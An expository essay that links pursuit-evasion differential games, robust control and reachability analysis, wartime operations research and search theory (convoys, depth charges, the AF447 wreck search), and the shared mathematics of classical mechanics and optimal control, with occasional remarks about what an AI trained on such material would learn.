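At every instant, one side picks the action that minimizes the bracket and the other picks the action that maximizes it. V is the cost when both play perfectly.

In some games the order of the minimum and the maximum matters. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who sees the other's choice first always wins. Isaacs's theory assumes that the order makes no difference. Bernhard points out that this holds automatically in a typical pursuit, because each player's action affects only that player's own movement. Weintraub, Pachter and Garcia (2020), in *An Introduction to Pursuit-evasion Differential Games*, add that the game becomes an ordinary control problem once all players but one have fixed their rules.

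### A chase on open ground

Suppose a pursuer who runs at 10 metres per second is 1,000 metres from an evader who runs at 6. Both can turn instantly. The cost is the time until capture, so L is 1, and the distance d between them is the only part of the state that matters.

Let a be the angle between the pursuer's course and the line to the evader, and b the angle between the evader's course and the direction straight away from the pursuer. The distance then changes at a rate of 6 cos b − 10 cos a. V doesn't depend on the clock, so the first term of the equation vanishes and leaves

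min over a of max over b of { 1 + V′(d) × (6 cos b − 10 cos a) } = 0

A longer distance takes longer to close, so V′ is positive. The evader does best with b = 0, running directly away, and the pursuer does best with a = 0, running directly at the evader. The equation becomes 1 − 4V′ = 0, so each metre of distance adds a quarter of a second to the capture time, and capture from 1,000 metres takes 250 seconds. If one player deviates from this strategy while the other sticks to it, the player who deviates can only do worse.

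### The homicidal chauffeur

Isaacs's best-known problem has a much less obvious answer. A driver tries to run over a pedestrian in an empty car park. The car is faster but has a minimum turning radius, while the pedestrian can change direction instantly.

Robertson, in *The Homicidal Chauffeur and Other Games*, sketches the condition under which the driver can always succeed:

c / R ≥ v arcsin v + √(1 − v²) − 1

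where c is how close the car must get, R is its turning radius and v is the pedestrian's speed as a fraction of the car's. For a car that turns in a 10-metre radius and must come within 1 metre, the critical speed is about 44% of the car's. A slower pedestrian cannot escape for ever. A faster one can, unless the car starts too close.

A pedestrian standing beside the car may be inside its turning circle, in which case the driver can't reach them by steering towards them and has to drive away first, then swing round. The Magnet's *The Homicidal Chauffeur Problem* quotes Isaacs's 1951 paper on the pedestrian's best reply, which is to chase the car to stay inside its turning circle, then turn and flee once the car starts to swerve back.

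This behaviour makes the equation hard to solve. In the open-ground chase, V changes smoothly with distance, but here a small step sideways can make the car just miss and have to go round again, so V jumps. Bernhard explains that examining a single path won't reveal all the places where the solution changes character. The solver has to work backwards from capture and build the paths from every starting position.

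The pedestrian's position as seen from the car takes only two numbers to describe, but this small example still took about twenty years to work out after the equation was known. *The Homicidal Chauffeur Problem* (Becker and Garcia, 2018) reports that Antony Merz identified 20 qualitatively different solutions in 1971. Which one applies depends on the players' speeds and the car's turning radius.

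### A guidance law that engineers already had

Games are far easier to solve when the motion is linear and the cost is quadratic. A computer can then find solutions even with many state variables. In 1965 Yu-Chi Ho, Arthur Bryson and Sheldon Baron studied a pursuit of this kind, in which the cost combines the square of the final miss distance with each side's effort. Bernhard (2015), in *Linear Quadratic Zero-Sum Two-Person Differential Games*, credits them with the first study of such games.

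For an interceptor on a near-collision course with its target, their solution is a rule called proportional navigation, which many missiles already used. The interceptor accelerates sideways by

K × closing speed × rate at which the line of sight to the target turns

If the line of sight doesn't turn, the interceptor and target are already on course to collide and no correction is needed. The game also gives the constant, K = 3 / (1 − e), where e is the target's capacity for effort as a fraction of the interceptor's. A target that can't manoeuvre gives K = 3, and one with two-fifths of the interceptor's capacity gives K = 5. Engineers had found from experience that values between 3 and 5 worked best.

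The theory thus explained a rule that engineers had already found in practice. An AI that learned guidance from engineering manuals could use the rule without ever encountering differential games.

### Wind as an opponent

Engineers also use the equation when there is no opponent. Suppose a drone has to hold its position along one line in the wind. Let x be its distance from the right place, u the velocity its controller commands and w the velocity the wind adds, so that x changes at a rate of u + w. The designer wants both the error and the effort to be small, so adds up x² + u² over the flight.

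Nobody knows what the wind will do. H-infinity control, the main theory of robust control, therefore looks for a controller with a guarantee: if the drone starts in the right place, the total of x² + u² will be at most γ² times the total of w², whatever the wind does. To find one, the designer sets L = x² + u² − γ²w² and lets the wind choose w to maximise the total. Trying V = Px² in the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation gives the controller u = −Px, with

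P = 1 / √(1 − 1/γ²)

For a very loose guarantee, P is close to 1, its value when the designer ignores the wind. With γ = 2, P is 1.15, and with γ = 1.25 it is 1.67, so a stricter guarantee requires a stronger correction for each metre of error. Below γ = 1 there is no solution, and no controller can give that guarantee.

The imaginary opponent can also represent the designer's mistakes. Başar and Bernhard (2008), in *A General Introduction to Minimax (H∞-Optimal) Designs*, describe the aim as acceptable performance for a whole family of plants. If the real plant belongs to that family, an error in the model does no more harm than the design allows for. According to *Disturbance Attenuation for Linear Systems Optimal Solutions and Nonlinear Control*, engineers posed the H-infinity problem in terms of frequencies before it was formulated as a game between control and disturbance.

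### Safety checks and capture sets

Reachability analysis, a method of proving that a machine is safe, solves a game of the same kind. *From Space to Time* (2025) sets the control input against a hostile disturbance. The engineer marks some states as failures, such as collisions, then computes every state from which the controller can avoid them whatever the disturbance does.

For example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop. If a slope or a wet road can reduce its braking by up to 1 metre per second squared, it may need as much as 50 metres. With 45 metres available, the car may still stop in time, but the state is unsafe under this analysis because it might not.

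Pursuit theorists call the edge of the safe set a barrier. On one side are the states where an evader can escape, and on the other are those where the pursuer can catch it, so computing the first set also gives the second. An engineer checking collision avoidance can treat the other aircraft as a pursuer to cover anything its pilot might do.

This makes it hard to leave strategy out of an AI for science and engineering. A developer who removed game theory as a separate subject would also remove the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation, and with it a standard way of designing controllers for uncertain conditions and of proving that machines are safe. An AI that designs machines should be good at both. The overlap is also old. INFORMS's *Brief Biography* of Isaacs lists a 1953 paper that used differential games to plan steel production. Developers could more easily remove particular applications,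 such as the literature on missile engagements, and keep the equation.

### What the equation leaves out

Isaacs's equation needs both players' dynamics, meaning how each can move, and a single cost that one minimises and the other maximises. Such a contest is zero-sum, because whatever one side gains the other loses. Two drivers who meet at a crossroads both want to avoid a crash, so their problem is not zero-sum.

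A player who mistakes the opponent's aim can lose a winnable game. In the open-ground chase, suppose the evader is running for a gate 900 metres away, at right angles to the line between the players, and will be safe on reaching it after 150 seconds. A pursuer who follows the solution and always runs at the evader's present position would need 156 seconds, which is too long. A pursuer who knows about the gate can head for a point on the evader's path and catch the evader there in 125 seconds. The guarantee of capture within 250 seconds was correct for a game in which the evader had no gate to reach.

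The standard theory also assumes that both players know the exact state at every moment. Weintraub and colleagues note that Isaacs considered games with restricted information the most vital area for future research. In *Deception in Asymmetric Information Homicidal Chauffeur Game*, Mahapatra, Jha and colleagues (2025) studied a driver who doesn't know the pedestrian's top speed and has to estimate it from the pedestrian's behavior. They proved that from some starting positions, the pedestrian gains nothing by hiding their top speed. Their simulations showed that from other positions, a pedestrian who starts slowly and speeds up later can survive longer than one who runs at full speed from the start.

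The number of states is a problem here too. A grid with 100 points per variable has a million points for three variables and 10²⁶ for the 13 that describe a quadrotor drone in flight. Bernhard wrote that, except for linear-quadratic games, no practical method existed for problems with more than three or four variables.

### What learned methods can do

Neural networks have since greatly raised that limit. In *Contract2Reach*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained networks to approximate V for the 13-variable quadrotor and for an artificial system with 40 variables. Of the states their method labelled safe, 0.24% were unsafe for the quadrotor and 3% for the 40-variable system. A rival method had an error rate of only 0.25% on the 40-variable system, but it divided the safe region's boundary into the wrong number of curves on 72% of the two-dimensional slices they checked, compared with 27%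 for theirs. These problems had one controller and no opponent, and a method that is wrong about even a few states doesn't prove that a machine is safe.

With an opponent, learning can go wrong unnoticed. *Low Residuals, Wrong Value* (Jimenez, Tejerina-Pérez and colleagues, 2026) uses a chase much like the one above, in a space that wraps round at the edges, because its exact answer can be written down. Networks were trained to satisfy the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation at randomly chosen points. A standard network satisfied it almost everywhere in all 30 runs, yet its capture times were wrong over most of the space. The functions it learned had false valleys, as if the pursuer could also catch the evader at places where no capture happens. A network that received the distance between the players as an input got the right answer in all 30 runs. The paper also gives a test that detects the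 false valleys without the exact answer, but the test relies on a property that many games lack.

The most striking results in real contests came from systems that didn't solve the equation. In 2023 Elia Kaufmann and colleagues at the University of Zurich reported that their racing drone, Swift, won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. In April 2025 a drone from Delft University of Technology, steering by a single camera, beat human champions in Abu Dhabi. Trials with fighter aircraft are harder to judge. The US Air Force and the research agency DARPA flew an AI-controlled F-16 against one with a human pilot in 2023 but didn't say which side won. In 2025 the Swedish manufacturer Saab let an AI agent fly a Gripen E in simulated long-range combat, including a flight against another real fighter.

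Swift learned by reinforcement learning in a simulator. It aimed for the fastest time whether it was ahead or behind, so even its races were closer to one-player control than to a game. Its designers needed an accurate simulator and a reward for getting through the gates quickly. An AI for designing drones would need the same kind of simulator, and withholding Isaacs's equation wouldn't stop anyone from using that simulator to train a racing pilot.

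## Wartime operations research and the spread of decision methods

The Second World War was a large-scale test of whether decision methods carry over from one subject to another. From 1939 the Royal Air Force attached scientists to its headquarters to study how crews used their weapons, work that the British called operational research and the Americans operations research. Very few of these scientists had served in the air force, and they had to work from whatever records the headquarters kept. If quantitative reasoning is a general skill, these outsiders should have been able to improve on the experts.

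The best-known results of wartime operations research came from groups led by Patrick Blackett, an experimental physicist who had fought at the Battle of Jutland in the First World War. In 1941 he became scientific adviser to Coastal Command, the part of the air force that hunted German submarines (U-boats), and he moved to the Admiralty the next year.

### Depth charges for the wrong submarine

In 1941 Coastal Command's aircraft dropped depth charges set to explode 100 to 150 feet down. According to McCue's *Blackett's War*, a review of Stephen Budiansky's book of the same name, planners chose this depth by estimating how deep a U-boat could get in the 50 seconds that passed, on average, between its disappearance and the aircraft's arrival.

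E. J. Williams, a physicist in Blackett's section, reviewed the records of attacks on U-boats up to August 1941. According to the Air Ministry's *The Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal Air Force* (1963), only about 1% of attacks had definitely sunk the U-boat, and another 2.5% had probably done so.

A depth charge was deadly only within 15 to 20 feet. Charges exploding at 100 feet were at about the right depth for a U-boat that had dived 50 seconds earlier, but at 6 knots it could by then be 500 feet from where it dived. A U-boat still on the surface was much easier to aim at, but a charge exploding 100 feet below did it little harm. The records showed that in about 40% of attacks the U-boat was either visible or had been out of sight for less than 15 seconds. Williams estimated that such a target was potentially worth ten times as much as one that had been under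 for longer, so these attacks made up 4 / 4.6, or 87%, of the total potential value. The depth setting should therefore suit these targets, even if that meant giving up on the rest.

According to the Air Ministry's history, attacks on U-boats became deadlier gradually. A more powerful explosive arrived in April 1942, and no fuse worked at 25 feet until that July. The chance that an attack on a visible U-boat would sink it rose from 2% or 3% in 1941 to about 40% in 1944, partly because of the new depth setting and partly because of better explosives and other improvements. In the popular version of the story, as told by HistoryNet, the new depth setting instantly made attacks five times as deadly.

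### The size of a convoy

The Admiralty believed that large convoys were more dangerous than small ones. It preferred convoys of about 40 merchant ships and allowed no more than 60. Blackett's group compared losses over the previous two years. In Blackett's account, quoted by the military history site Weapons and Warfare, convoys averaging 32 ships had lost 2.5% of their ships, and convoys averaging 54 had lost 1.1%. That is about 0.8 ships per small convoy and 0.6 per large one.

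The group then spent several weeks looking for an explanation, partly in the accounts of captured U-boat crews. It found that a large convoy was about as likely to be sighted as a small one. A U-boat's chance of getting past the escorts depended on the number of escorts per mile of perimeter. Once inside, a U-boat sank about the same number of ships whatever the convoy's size, because there were always more than enough targets.

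If a convoy of 60 ships covers three times the area of a convoy of 20, its perimeter is only √3, or about 1.7, times as long. The Admiralty's rule assigned five escorts to a convoy of 20 and nine to a convoy of 60, so both had almost the same number of escorts per mile of perimeter. The large convoy should therefore lose about as many ships as one of the small ones, so combining three small convoys would cut the total loss by two-thirds and free six escorts.

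Before recommending larger convoys, Blackett asked himself what size of convoy he would want his own children to cross the Atlantic in. The Admiralty changed its orders in spring 1943, after weeks of argument, and convoys of up to a hundred ships were soon crossing. American figures match the British ones. *Convoying and Escorting of Shipping*, a US Navy analysis, covers 114 convoys that crossed the western Atlantic between July 1942 and March 1943. They lost about one ship each, whether they had 20 ships or 60.

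The same analysis shows that the right policy depends on the choice of goal. Ships in convoy wait for each other in port and travel at the speed of the slowest, so American coastal ships in convoy carried only 69% of the cargo they could have carried sailing alone. Assuming monthly losses at sea of 4% in convoy and 20% outside it, the analysts calculated that convoys would deliver more cargo in total only after six or seven months. The choice therefore depended on how long the war would last, just as repairing the factory machine was worthwhile only with at least three periods left.

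How well a tactic worked also depended on the enemy's response. The Navy's analysts estimated that convoys should make ships ten times safer, but they turned out to make them only about five times safer. The analysts suggested that U-boats were calling in others to attack in packs, so that about two reached each convoy instead of one.

### Searching at random

Blackett's group started from data and looked for a theory afterwards, if at all. McCue notes that the Americans started with theory. When the Navy showed the physicist Philip Morse a room full of reports on submarine actions, his team asked to think about the problem before reading them. Richardson writes in *Search Theory* that the team had established many of the basic concepts of search theory by spring 1942. The mathematician Bernard Koopman was the theory's main author.

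Suppose an aircraft flies at speed v for time t over an area A that contains one submarine, and its crew detects anything within a strip of width w. The aircraft sweeps an area of wvt. If it never covers the same water twice, its chance of finding the submarine is wvt/A. If its path wanders at random, some of the effort goes on water it has already searched. Cut the path into n short pieces and scatter them independently. Each piece misses the submarine with probability 1 − wvt/(nA), so all of them miss with that probability raised to the power n. As n grows, this approaches exp(−wvt/A), and the chance of detection is

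1 − exp(−wvt/A)

With a sweep width w of 4 nautical miles, a speed v of 120 knots, a search time t of 10 hours and an area A of 10,000 square nautical miles, wvt/A is 0.48. A random search then has about a 38% chance of detecting the target, compared with 48% for a search without overlaps. Doubling the random search's time raises its chance only to 62%, and reaching 90% takes 48 hours.

The formula works equally well for a lifeboat or a lost hiker, because nothing in its derivation is specific to submarines. The value of w depends on the sensor, the weather, the altitude and the size of the target, and can be found only from trials or operational records. If haze halves w, the chance of detection after 10 hours falls from 38% to 21%.

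Koopman also worked out how to divide search effort between areas. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the submarine is in one area of 10,000 square nautical miles and a 30% chance that it is in another of the same size. The aircraft should spend each hour where the submarine is most likely to be, given that the search has not found it yet. It should therefore search the likelier area for about 18 hours. If it has found nothing by then, the submarine is equally likely to be in either area, and the aircraft should divide its remaining time evenly between them.

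### A bomb, a submarine and an airliner

Analysts later applied this reasoning to lost objects. In January 1966 an American bomber broke up over Palomares, Spain, and one of its four hydrogen bombs fell into the sea. Mathematicians helped the Navy keep track of how thoroughly it had searched each area. But their work probably contributed little to the bomb's recovery, because a fisherman, Francisco Simó Orts, had seen it come down by parachute, and a small submersible found it close to the place he pointed out.

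Search theory deserves more credit for finding the USS *Scorpion*, a nuclear submarine that disappeared in the Atlantic in May 1968. The searchers weighted several scenarios for the sinking and simulated where the wreck would come to rest in each. The Navy found the wreck that October, a few hundred yards from the most probable square on the resulting map.

The best-documented case is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009 with 228 people on board. After searches over two years failed to find the wreck, Stone, Keller and colleagues made a probability map for the French investigators, which they describe in *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (2014).

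They knew that the aircraft had come down within 40 nautical miles of its last reported position. They gave a weight of 35% to its being anywhere in that circle with equal probability and 35% to a pattern based on nine earlier accidents. The remaining 30% went to a simulation that traced floating bodies back through the currents. They represented the mixture by 75,000 possible locations, each with a probability. After each failed search, they updated the probability of every location by Bayes' rule:

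new probability = old probability × (1 − chance that the search would have found a wreck there), divided by whatever makes the total 1

The flight recorders carried acoustic beacons, and ships had listened for them in 2009. Stone and colleagues estimated a 0.77 chance that the ships would have heard a beacon within range, allowing for damage in the crash. A simplified version with two areas shows how the updating works.

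| Stage | Area 1 | Area 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Before any search | 50% | 50% |
| Ships hear no beacon in Area 1 (0.77 chance of detection) | 19% | 81% |
| Sonar finds no wreck in Area 2 (0.90 chance of detection) | 70% | 30% |

The failed search of Area 2 makes Area 1 the better choice again, even though Area 1 has already been searched. If neither beacon worked, listening in Area 1 gave no information, and the final probability for Area 1 rises to 91%.

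Stone and colleagues doubted that the beacons had worked, so they also made a map that assumed both had failed. In 2011 a new search began near the centre of the circle, in waters the ships had already covered, and found the wreck on 3 April, after about a week. It lay in a high-probability area of the second map. Investigators recovered one of the beacons, connected it to a charged battery and got no signal.

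In *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* (2014), the statistician A. H. Welsh observed that the search would have failed if its planners had ruled out the areas already searched. The *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper* (2014) concedes that if the beacons had worked, the ships would very probably have found the wreck without Bayesian analysis. It adds that the US Coast Guard uses a Bayesian planning program every day to search for people and boats lost at sea.

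### Mathematics or access?

Most of the wartime mathematics was simple. In an interview from The Santiago Boys, the historian David Edgerton points out that businesses and armed forces had long assessed their own operations. It was new for scientists to do this work, but the larger change may have been their position within these organizations.

Others, for example, had recognised the importance of attacking U-boats on the surface before Williams did. The Air Ministry's history mentions a paper that made this point in December 1939, and Coastal Command's staff knew it too, but the depth settings stayed the same. *Some Reflections upon the Battle of the Atlantic, 1939-1945* describes an even earlier case, a mathematical analysis of convoy defence by Appleyard, an electrical engineer who served as a naval officer in the First World War. The Admiralty printed the analysis in 1918 and ignored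 it.

Analysts also did worse when they lost contact with commanders. In 1943 the air force moved Fighter Command's research section away from its headquarters, and the quality of the section's work soon fell. Blackett and Williams wanted more heavy bombers for the war against U-boats. US Navy figures for late 1942 show that U-boats in contact with a convoy torpedoed 1.75 ships a day when the convoy had no air cover and 0.60 when it did. Even with Blackett's access to commanders, rivalries between and within the services left their analysis with little influence. Air Marshal John Slessor later objected that nobody could forecast a battle "by doing sums", although he also called operational research essential to any modern air force.

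Access to the attack reports was not enough either, since the officers had them all along. In a 1941 memorandum reprinted in the Air Ministry's history, Blackett described the kind of error that trained analysts avoid. Suppose engineers calculate that weapon A is 50% more effective than weapon B, but in action A has two successes and B has four. If crews used both equally often and the engineers are right, B would still get at least four of six successes about 18% of the time, so six successes are too few to settle which weapon is better.

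The historian William Thomas argues that Blackett and Morse both saw science as creative work that relied on individual skill and judgement. That fits McCue's observation that the analysts found the most valuable questions themselves. The theory was useful to people who could notice a good question, get the data and persuade someone to act. An AI system would need to do the same, so what developers connect it to may matter more than whether it has seen Koopman's formula.

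### Into factories, warehouses and RAND

According to INFORMS's *The Origins of OR*, Blackett's interest in the subject waned after the war. Morse and the chemist George Kimball turned their group's experience into a textbook, *Methods of Operations Research*. It advised analysts to look for improvements by a factor of three or more, because operational data were seldom good enough to establish smaller ones.

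Industry often had better data and many more variables, and the mathematics was more useful there. In 1947 George Dantzig, who was working on planning for the US Air Force, devised the simplex method for finding the best plan when the goal and all the limits are linear. In an early test, clerks with desk calculators used it to find the cheapest diet that met nine nutritional requirements from 77 foods. This took them about 120 working days and gave a cost of $39.69 a year. The economist George Stigler had already reached $39.93, only 24 cents more, by informed trial and error. But the simplex method also worked on problems too large for trial and error, and oil companies were soon using it to blend petrol.

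RAND, where Bellman developed dynamic programming and Isaacs his differential games, brought such methods to logistics and strategy. In 1951 Kenneth Arrow, Theodore Harris and Jacob Marschak published an analysis of how much stock a warehouse should hold. Their rule is to order nothing until stock falls below one level, then order enough to reach a higher one. This problem has the same structure as the machine problem, with stock in place of wear and an order in place of a repair.

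RAND's most influential early study depended less on calculation than on the choice of question. The Air Force had asked where to build overseas bomber bases. Albert Wohlstetter's team asked instead what would happen if the Soviet Union attacked first, and concluded that bombers stationed abroad would be destroyed on the ground. They recommended keeping the bombers in the United States and using foreign bases only for refuelling. The team needed dozens of briefings to persuade the Air Force.

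### Body counts and fire stations

Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary from 1961 to 1968, recruited several RAND analysts and demanded extensive statistics. The Vietnam War had no moving front line to show who was winning, so the army measured progress by counting enemy dead. Officers' careers depended partly on the count. When Douglas Kinnard, a retired general, later surveyed generals who had served there, 61% said that the figures were often inflated.

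Even an accurate body count would have been a poor guide to progress in Vietnam. McNamara's systems analysis office, run by Alain Enthoven, found that the enemy started most of the fighting and could therefore keep its losses at a level it could bear. Enthoven and Wayne Smith replied to critics in *How Much Is Enough?* (1971) that the war had suffered from too little analysis. This is a better defense of the analysts than of their method, because the Defense Department, which included their office, had made the body count its measure of success.

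In New York, RAND helped the fire department decide where to put its companies as the number of fires rose. One of its results was a square-root law, under which the average distance to a fire is proportional to

√(area / number of available companies)

Closing one of nine fire companies lengthens the average journey to a fire by 6%. But if four of the nine are usually out fighting fires, the closure leaves four available instead of five, and the journey lengthens by 12%. From 1972 the city closed or moved dozens of companies, many of them in poor districts with frequent fires. In *The Fires* (2010), the journalist Joe Flood argues that the model used to choose them assumed every company was waiting in its station, which made closures in the busiest districts look harmless. The project's defenders reply that a city short of money would have closed companies anyway. Peter Kolesar, who had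 worked on the project, and Linda Green counted it among the field's successes in 2004. Several other cities adopted its models.

Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who taught planning and design at Berkeley, gave a more general explanation of such failures in 1973. They called problems of social policy "wicked" because people disagree about what the problem is, no test shows that it has been solved, and every attempt to solve it has lasting consequences. In the terms of a Markov decision process, people cannot list the states and actions or agree on the reward, and they have no safe way to explore. The objection applies much more to urban poverty than to depth charges, where everyone agreed that the aim was to sink U-boats.

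Russell Ackoff, who co-wrote one of the first operations research textbooks, criticized the field in his 1979 paper *The Future of Operational Research is Past*. He argued that practitioners had become attached to their techniques and looked for problems to fit them. The best solution to a model is not the best solution to the real problem if the model leaves out something important, and that solution gets worse as conditions change. Ackoff wrote that managers face "messes", systems of interacting problems, and that solving each problem separately can make the whole worse.

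Some operations researchers accepted much of this. Peter Checkland and Jonathan Rosenhead, among others, developed methods for helping a group agree on what its problem is before anyone builds a model. Others pointed to results. In 1992 American Airlines estimated that deciding mathematically how many discount seats to sell had earned it $1.4 billion in three years. Under the basic rule, if a full fare is $400 and a discount fare is $150, the airline should hold a seat back as long as the chance that a full-fare passenger will book it later is above 37.5%. The airline knew its fares, had records of past bookings, and could change the number of discount seats whenever the forecast changed.

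## The equations that mechanics and optimal control share

Blackett, Williams and Morse were all physicists, and physicists already had much of the mathematics that Bellman later applied to decisions. The central equation of optimal control differs by little more than a minus sign from one that William Rowan Hamilton and Carl Jacobi found in the 1830s and that physics students still learn. An AI trained on mechanics would still encounter the mechanics version even if its developers had removed every control textbook from its training data.

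### The fastest way down

In June 1696 Johann Bernoulli challenged other mathematicians to find the curve along which a body slides from one point to a lower one in the least time. The curve is called the brachistochrone, from the Greek for "shortest time". Newton, Leibniz and three others also solved the problem.

Bernoulli's own solution, which appeared in May 1697, treated the body as a ray of light. Light takes the fastest path between two points, so when it passes from one material to another, it bends so that sin θ / speed stays the same, where θ is the ray's angle from the vertical. A body that has fallen a height y moves at a speed of √(2gy), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Bernoulli divided the space into thin horizontal layers and gave light the body's speed in each. As the layers become thinner, the ray's path approaches a cycloid, the path of a point on the rim of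 a rolling wheel. To reach a point 2 metres down and 3.14 metres across, a body takes 1.00 seconds on the cycloid and 1.19 seconds on a straight ramp.

Sussmann and Willems argued in 1997 that this was the birth of optimal control, because Bernoulli asked for the best path of a moving body whose speed obeys a physical law. (They admit to some bias, since both are control theorists and one was a professor at Groningen.)

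### From the action to the Hamilton-Jacobi equation

Mechanics treats every motion in a similar way. The Lagrangian L is the kinetic energy minus the potential energy. For a particle of mass m and velocity u,

L(x, u) = ½mu² − Φ(x)

where Φ(x) is the potential energy at position x. The total of L over the time of a journey is the action. According to the principle of stationary action, a particle that travels between two points in a given time follows a path whose action doesn't change, to first order, when the path changes slightly. On a short enough journey, this path has the least action.

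Now suppose that someone can choose the velocity at every moment and has to pay L(x, u) per second. The particle must reach a point y at time T, and V(x, t) is again the lowest cost still to come. By Bellman's principle of optimality, the best plan consists of one short step and the best continuation:

V(x, t) = min over u of { L(x, u) dt + V(x + u dt, t + dt) }

For a very short step, the last term equals V(x, t) + Vₜ dt + Vₓ u dt, where Vₜ and Vₓ are the rates at which V changes with time and position. Subtracting V(x, t) from both sides and dividing by dt leaves

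−Vₜ = min over u of { L(x, u) + Vₓ u }

This is the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman (HJB) equation again, with the velocity as the control. For the particle, the bracket is smallest when u = −Vₓ/m, and substituting this gives

Vₜ = Vₓ²/(2m) + Φ(x)

The right-hand side is the total energy of a particle whose momentum is −Vₓ. Physicists call the energy, as a function of position and momentum, the Hamiltonian H(x, p), so the equation reads Vₜ = H(x, −Vₓ). Setting S = −V turns it into

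Sₜ + H(x, Sₓ) = 0

which is the Hamilton-Jacobi equation of mechanics. The minus sign comes from a difference in custom. Control theorists fix the destination and add up the cost still to come, while physicists usually fix the start and add up the action so far.

A free particle, with no potential energy, provides a check. Its solution is

V = m(x − y)² / (2(T − t))

Here Vₜ and Vₓ²/(2m) both equal m(x − y)² / (2(T − t)²), so the equation holds. The best velocity, −Vₓ/m, is (y − x)/(T − t), the remaining distance divided by the remaining time. A particle that follows it moves at constant velocity, as Newton's first law says it should when no force acts on it. For example, a 2-kilogram particle with 10 metres to cover in 5 seconds should move at a steady 2 metres per second, at a cost of 20. Covering the distance at 4 metres per second and then waiting would cost 40.

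*Path integrals and symmetry breaking for optimal control theory* (Kappen, 2008) derives nearly the same formula from a control problem without physics. The cost is ½Ru² per second for applying a control u, plus ½αx(T)² for being a distance x(T) from the target at the final time T. As α grows, the lowest cost from distance x at time t approaches Rx² / (2(T − t)), where R, the weight on effort, replaces the mass.

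### Pontryagin's maximum principle

Solving the HJB equation means finding V for every possible state. In 1956 the Soviet mathematician Lev Pontryagin and his students formulated a condition that involves only one path. It adds a second variable, the costate p, and defines

H(x, u, p) = p f(x, u) − L(x, u)

where f is the rate at which the state changes. Along an optimal path, three things hold:

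1. The state changes at the rate ∂H/∂p, which is f.
2. The costate changes at the rate −∂H/∂x.
3. At every moment, the control is the permitted one that makes H largest.

(The full theorem also multiplies L by a constant, to cover some degenerate cases.)

Where V is smooth, the costate equals −Vₓ, the rate at which the remaining cost falls as x increases. For the particle, f = u, so H = pu − ½mu² + Φ(x). This is largest when p = mu, so the costate is the momentum. The second condition then becomes Newton's second law, that the rate of change of momentum equals the force.

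| Mechanics | Optimal control |
|---|---|
| Position | State |
| Velocity | Control |
| Lagrangian | Running cost |
| Momentum | Costate |
| Hamilton's equations | Pontryagin's first two conditions |
| Hamilton-Jacobi equation | HJB equation |

The third condition has no counterpart in an ordinary mechanics course because Hamilton eliminated the velocity from the function before writing the equations. Sussmann and Willems argue that keeping it would have made the maximum principle an obvious guess.

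It matters most when the control has limits. Suppose a car must travel 100 metres from rest and stop, as quickly as possible, and can accelerate or brake at up to 4 metres per second squared. Its state is its position and speed v, and the cost is 1 per second, so H = p₁v + p₂u − 1, where u is the acceleration. H is largest at full acceleration if p₂ is positive and at full braking if p₂ is negative. The second condition keeps p₁ constant and makes p₂ change at a constant rate, so p₂ changes sign at most once. The car should therefore accelerate fully for 5 seconds and then brake fully for 5. A physics student who set the derivative of H with respect to u to zero would not find this answer, because the best control is always at one of its limits.

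### Where the likeness ends

The action of a real motion need not be the least possible. Gray and Taylor (2007), in *When action is not least*, compare such a motion to a route along a great circle of the globe, which is the shortest route only if it covers less than half the circle. On a longer arc, adding a wiggle makes the route longer, but shifting the whole route sideways can make it shorter. They show that action is likewise a minimum for short motions, often neither a minimum nor a maximum for long ones, and never a true maximum.

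If a weight on a spring takes 2 seconds to swing out and back, its motion minimizes the action over intervals shorter than 1 second. Over longer intervals, no path has the least action, because wider and wider detours lower it without limit. The weight still moves as usual, but the control problem with the same Lagrangian has no solution.

Most control problems avoid this because their costs can't be negative. The Lagrangian subtracts potential energy, whereas a control cost normally adds a penalty for being in the wrong place. Kappen points out that this reverses the sign of the potential. If the penalty grows with the square of the distance from a target and plenty of time is left, the controlled system approaches the target more and more slowly, like a ball with just enough speed to reach the top of a hill, instead of oscillating as a mass on a spring would.

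Mechanics also involves no choice, since a thrown ball's position and momentum, together with the forces on it, determine what it does next. A controller starts with only the position. The final cost determines the costate at the end of the path, and the planner has to work out the costate at the start.

Solving the HJB equation also gives a feedback law, which specifies the best control in every state. *Terminally constrained flow-based generative models from an optimal control perspective* (2026) contrasts this with a schedule, which specifies the controls for only one trajectory. Suppose the 2-kilogram particle has covered 4 of its 10 metres after 2 seconds when a gust blows it back 3 metres. The schedule still prescribes 2 metres per second, so the particle ends 3 metres short. The feedback law divides the remaining 9 metres by the remaining 3 seconds and raises the speed to 3 metres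 per second.

### Noise, and an equation that becomes linear

Random disturbances add a term to the HJB equation, ½νVₓₓ, where ν is the strength of the noise and Vₓₓ measures how V curves. In the free-particle problem, noise raises the cost but doesn't change the best velocity, while in other problems it changes the whole plan. In Kappen's example, a drunken spider can go home over a narrow bridge or around a lake. The bridge is shorter, so the spider should take it when sober. But if it sways enough, it will almost certainly fall into the lake, so it should walk around.

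Noise can also make it worth delaying a choice. Suppose a particle must pass through one of two narrow slits, at x = 1 and x = −1, in T seconds' time. With ν = 1, the best velocity is

u = (tanh(x/T) − x) / T

At x = 0.5 with 2 seconds left, the control is −0.13, so the controller steers the particle back towards the middle, because random drift could still carry it to either side. With half a second left, the control is +0.52, and the controller steers the particle towards the nearer slit.

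The noisy HJB equation is hard to solve because it contains the square of Vₓ. If effort costs ½Ru² and being at x costs C(x) per second, it reads

−Vₜ = −Vₓ²/(2R) + C(x) + ½νVₓₓ

Kappen substitutes V = −λ log ψ, with λ = νR. The curvature term then produces a square that exactly cancels the first one, leaving

ψₜ = C(x)ψ/λ − ½νψₓₓ

This equation is linear, and its solution is an average over random paths, which gives path-integral control its name. To find the best control:

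1. Simulate many paths from the present state with no control at all, only noise.
2. Give each path a weight of exp(−cost/λ).
3. Take the weighted average of the first random push on each path, and steer that way.

If one path starts with a push of +1 and has a penalty of 1, and another starts with a push of −1 and has a penalty of 3, then with λ = 1 their weights are 0.37 and 0.05, and the weighted average push is +0.76. The simulations can be very wasteful. In a problem with two slits, 100 paths guided by a rough solution gave much better results than 100,000 unguided ones. The method also requires noise and control to act in the same directions, and the penalty on control to be small where noise is strong.

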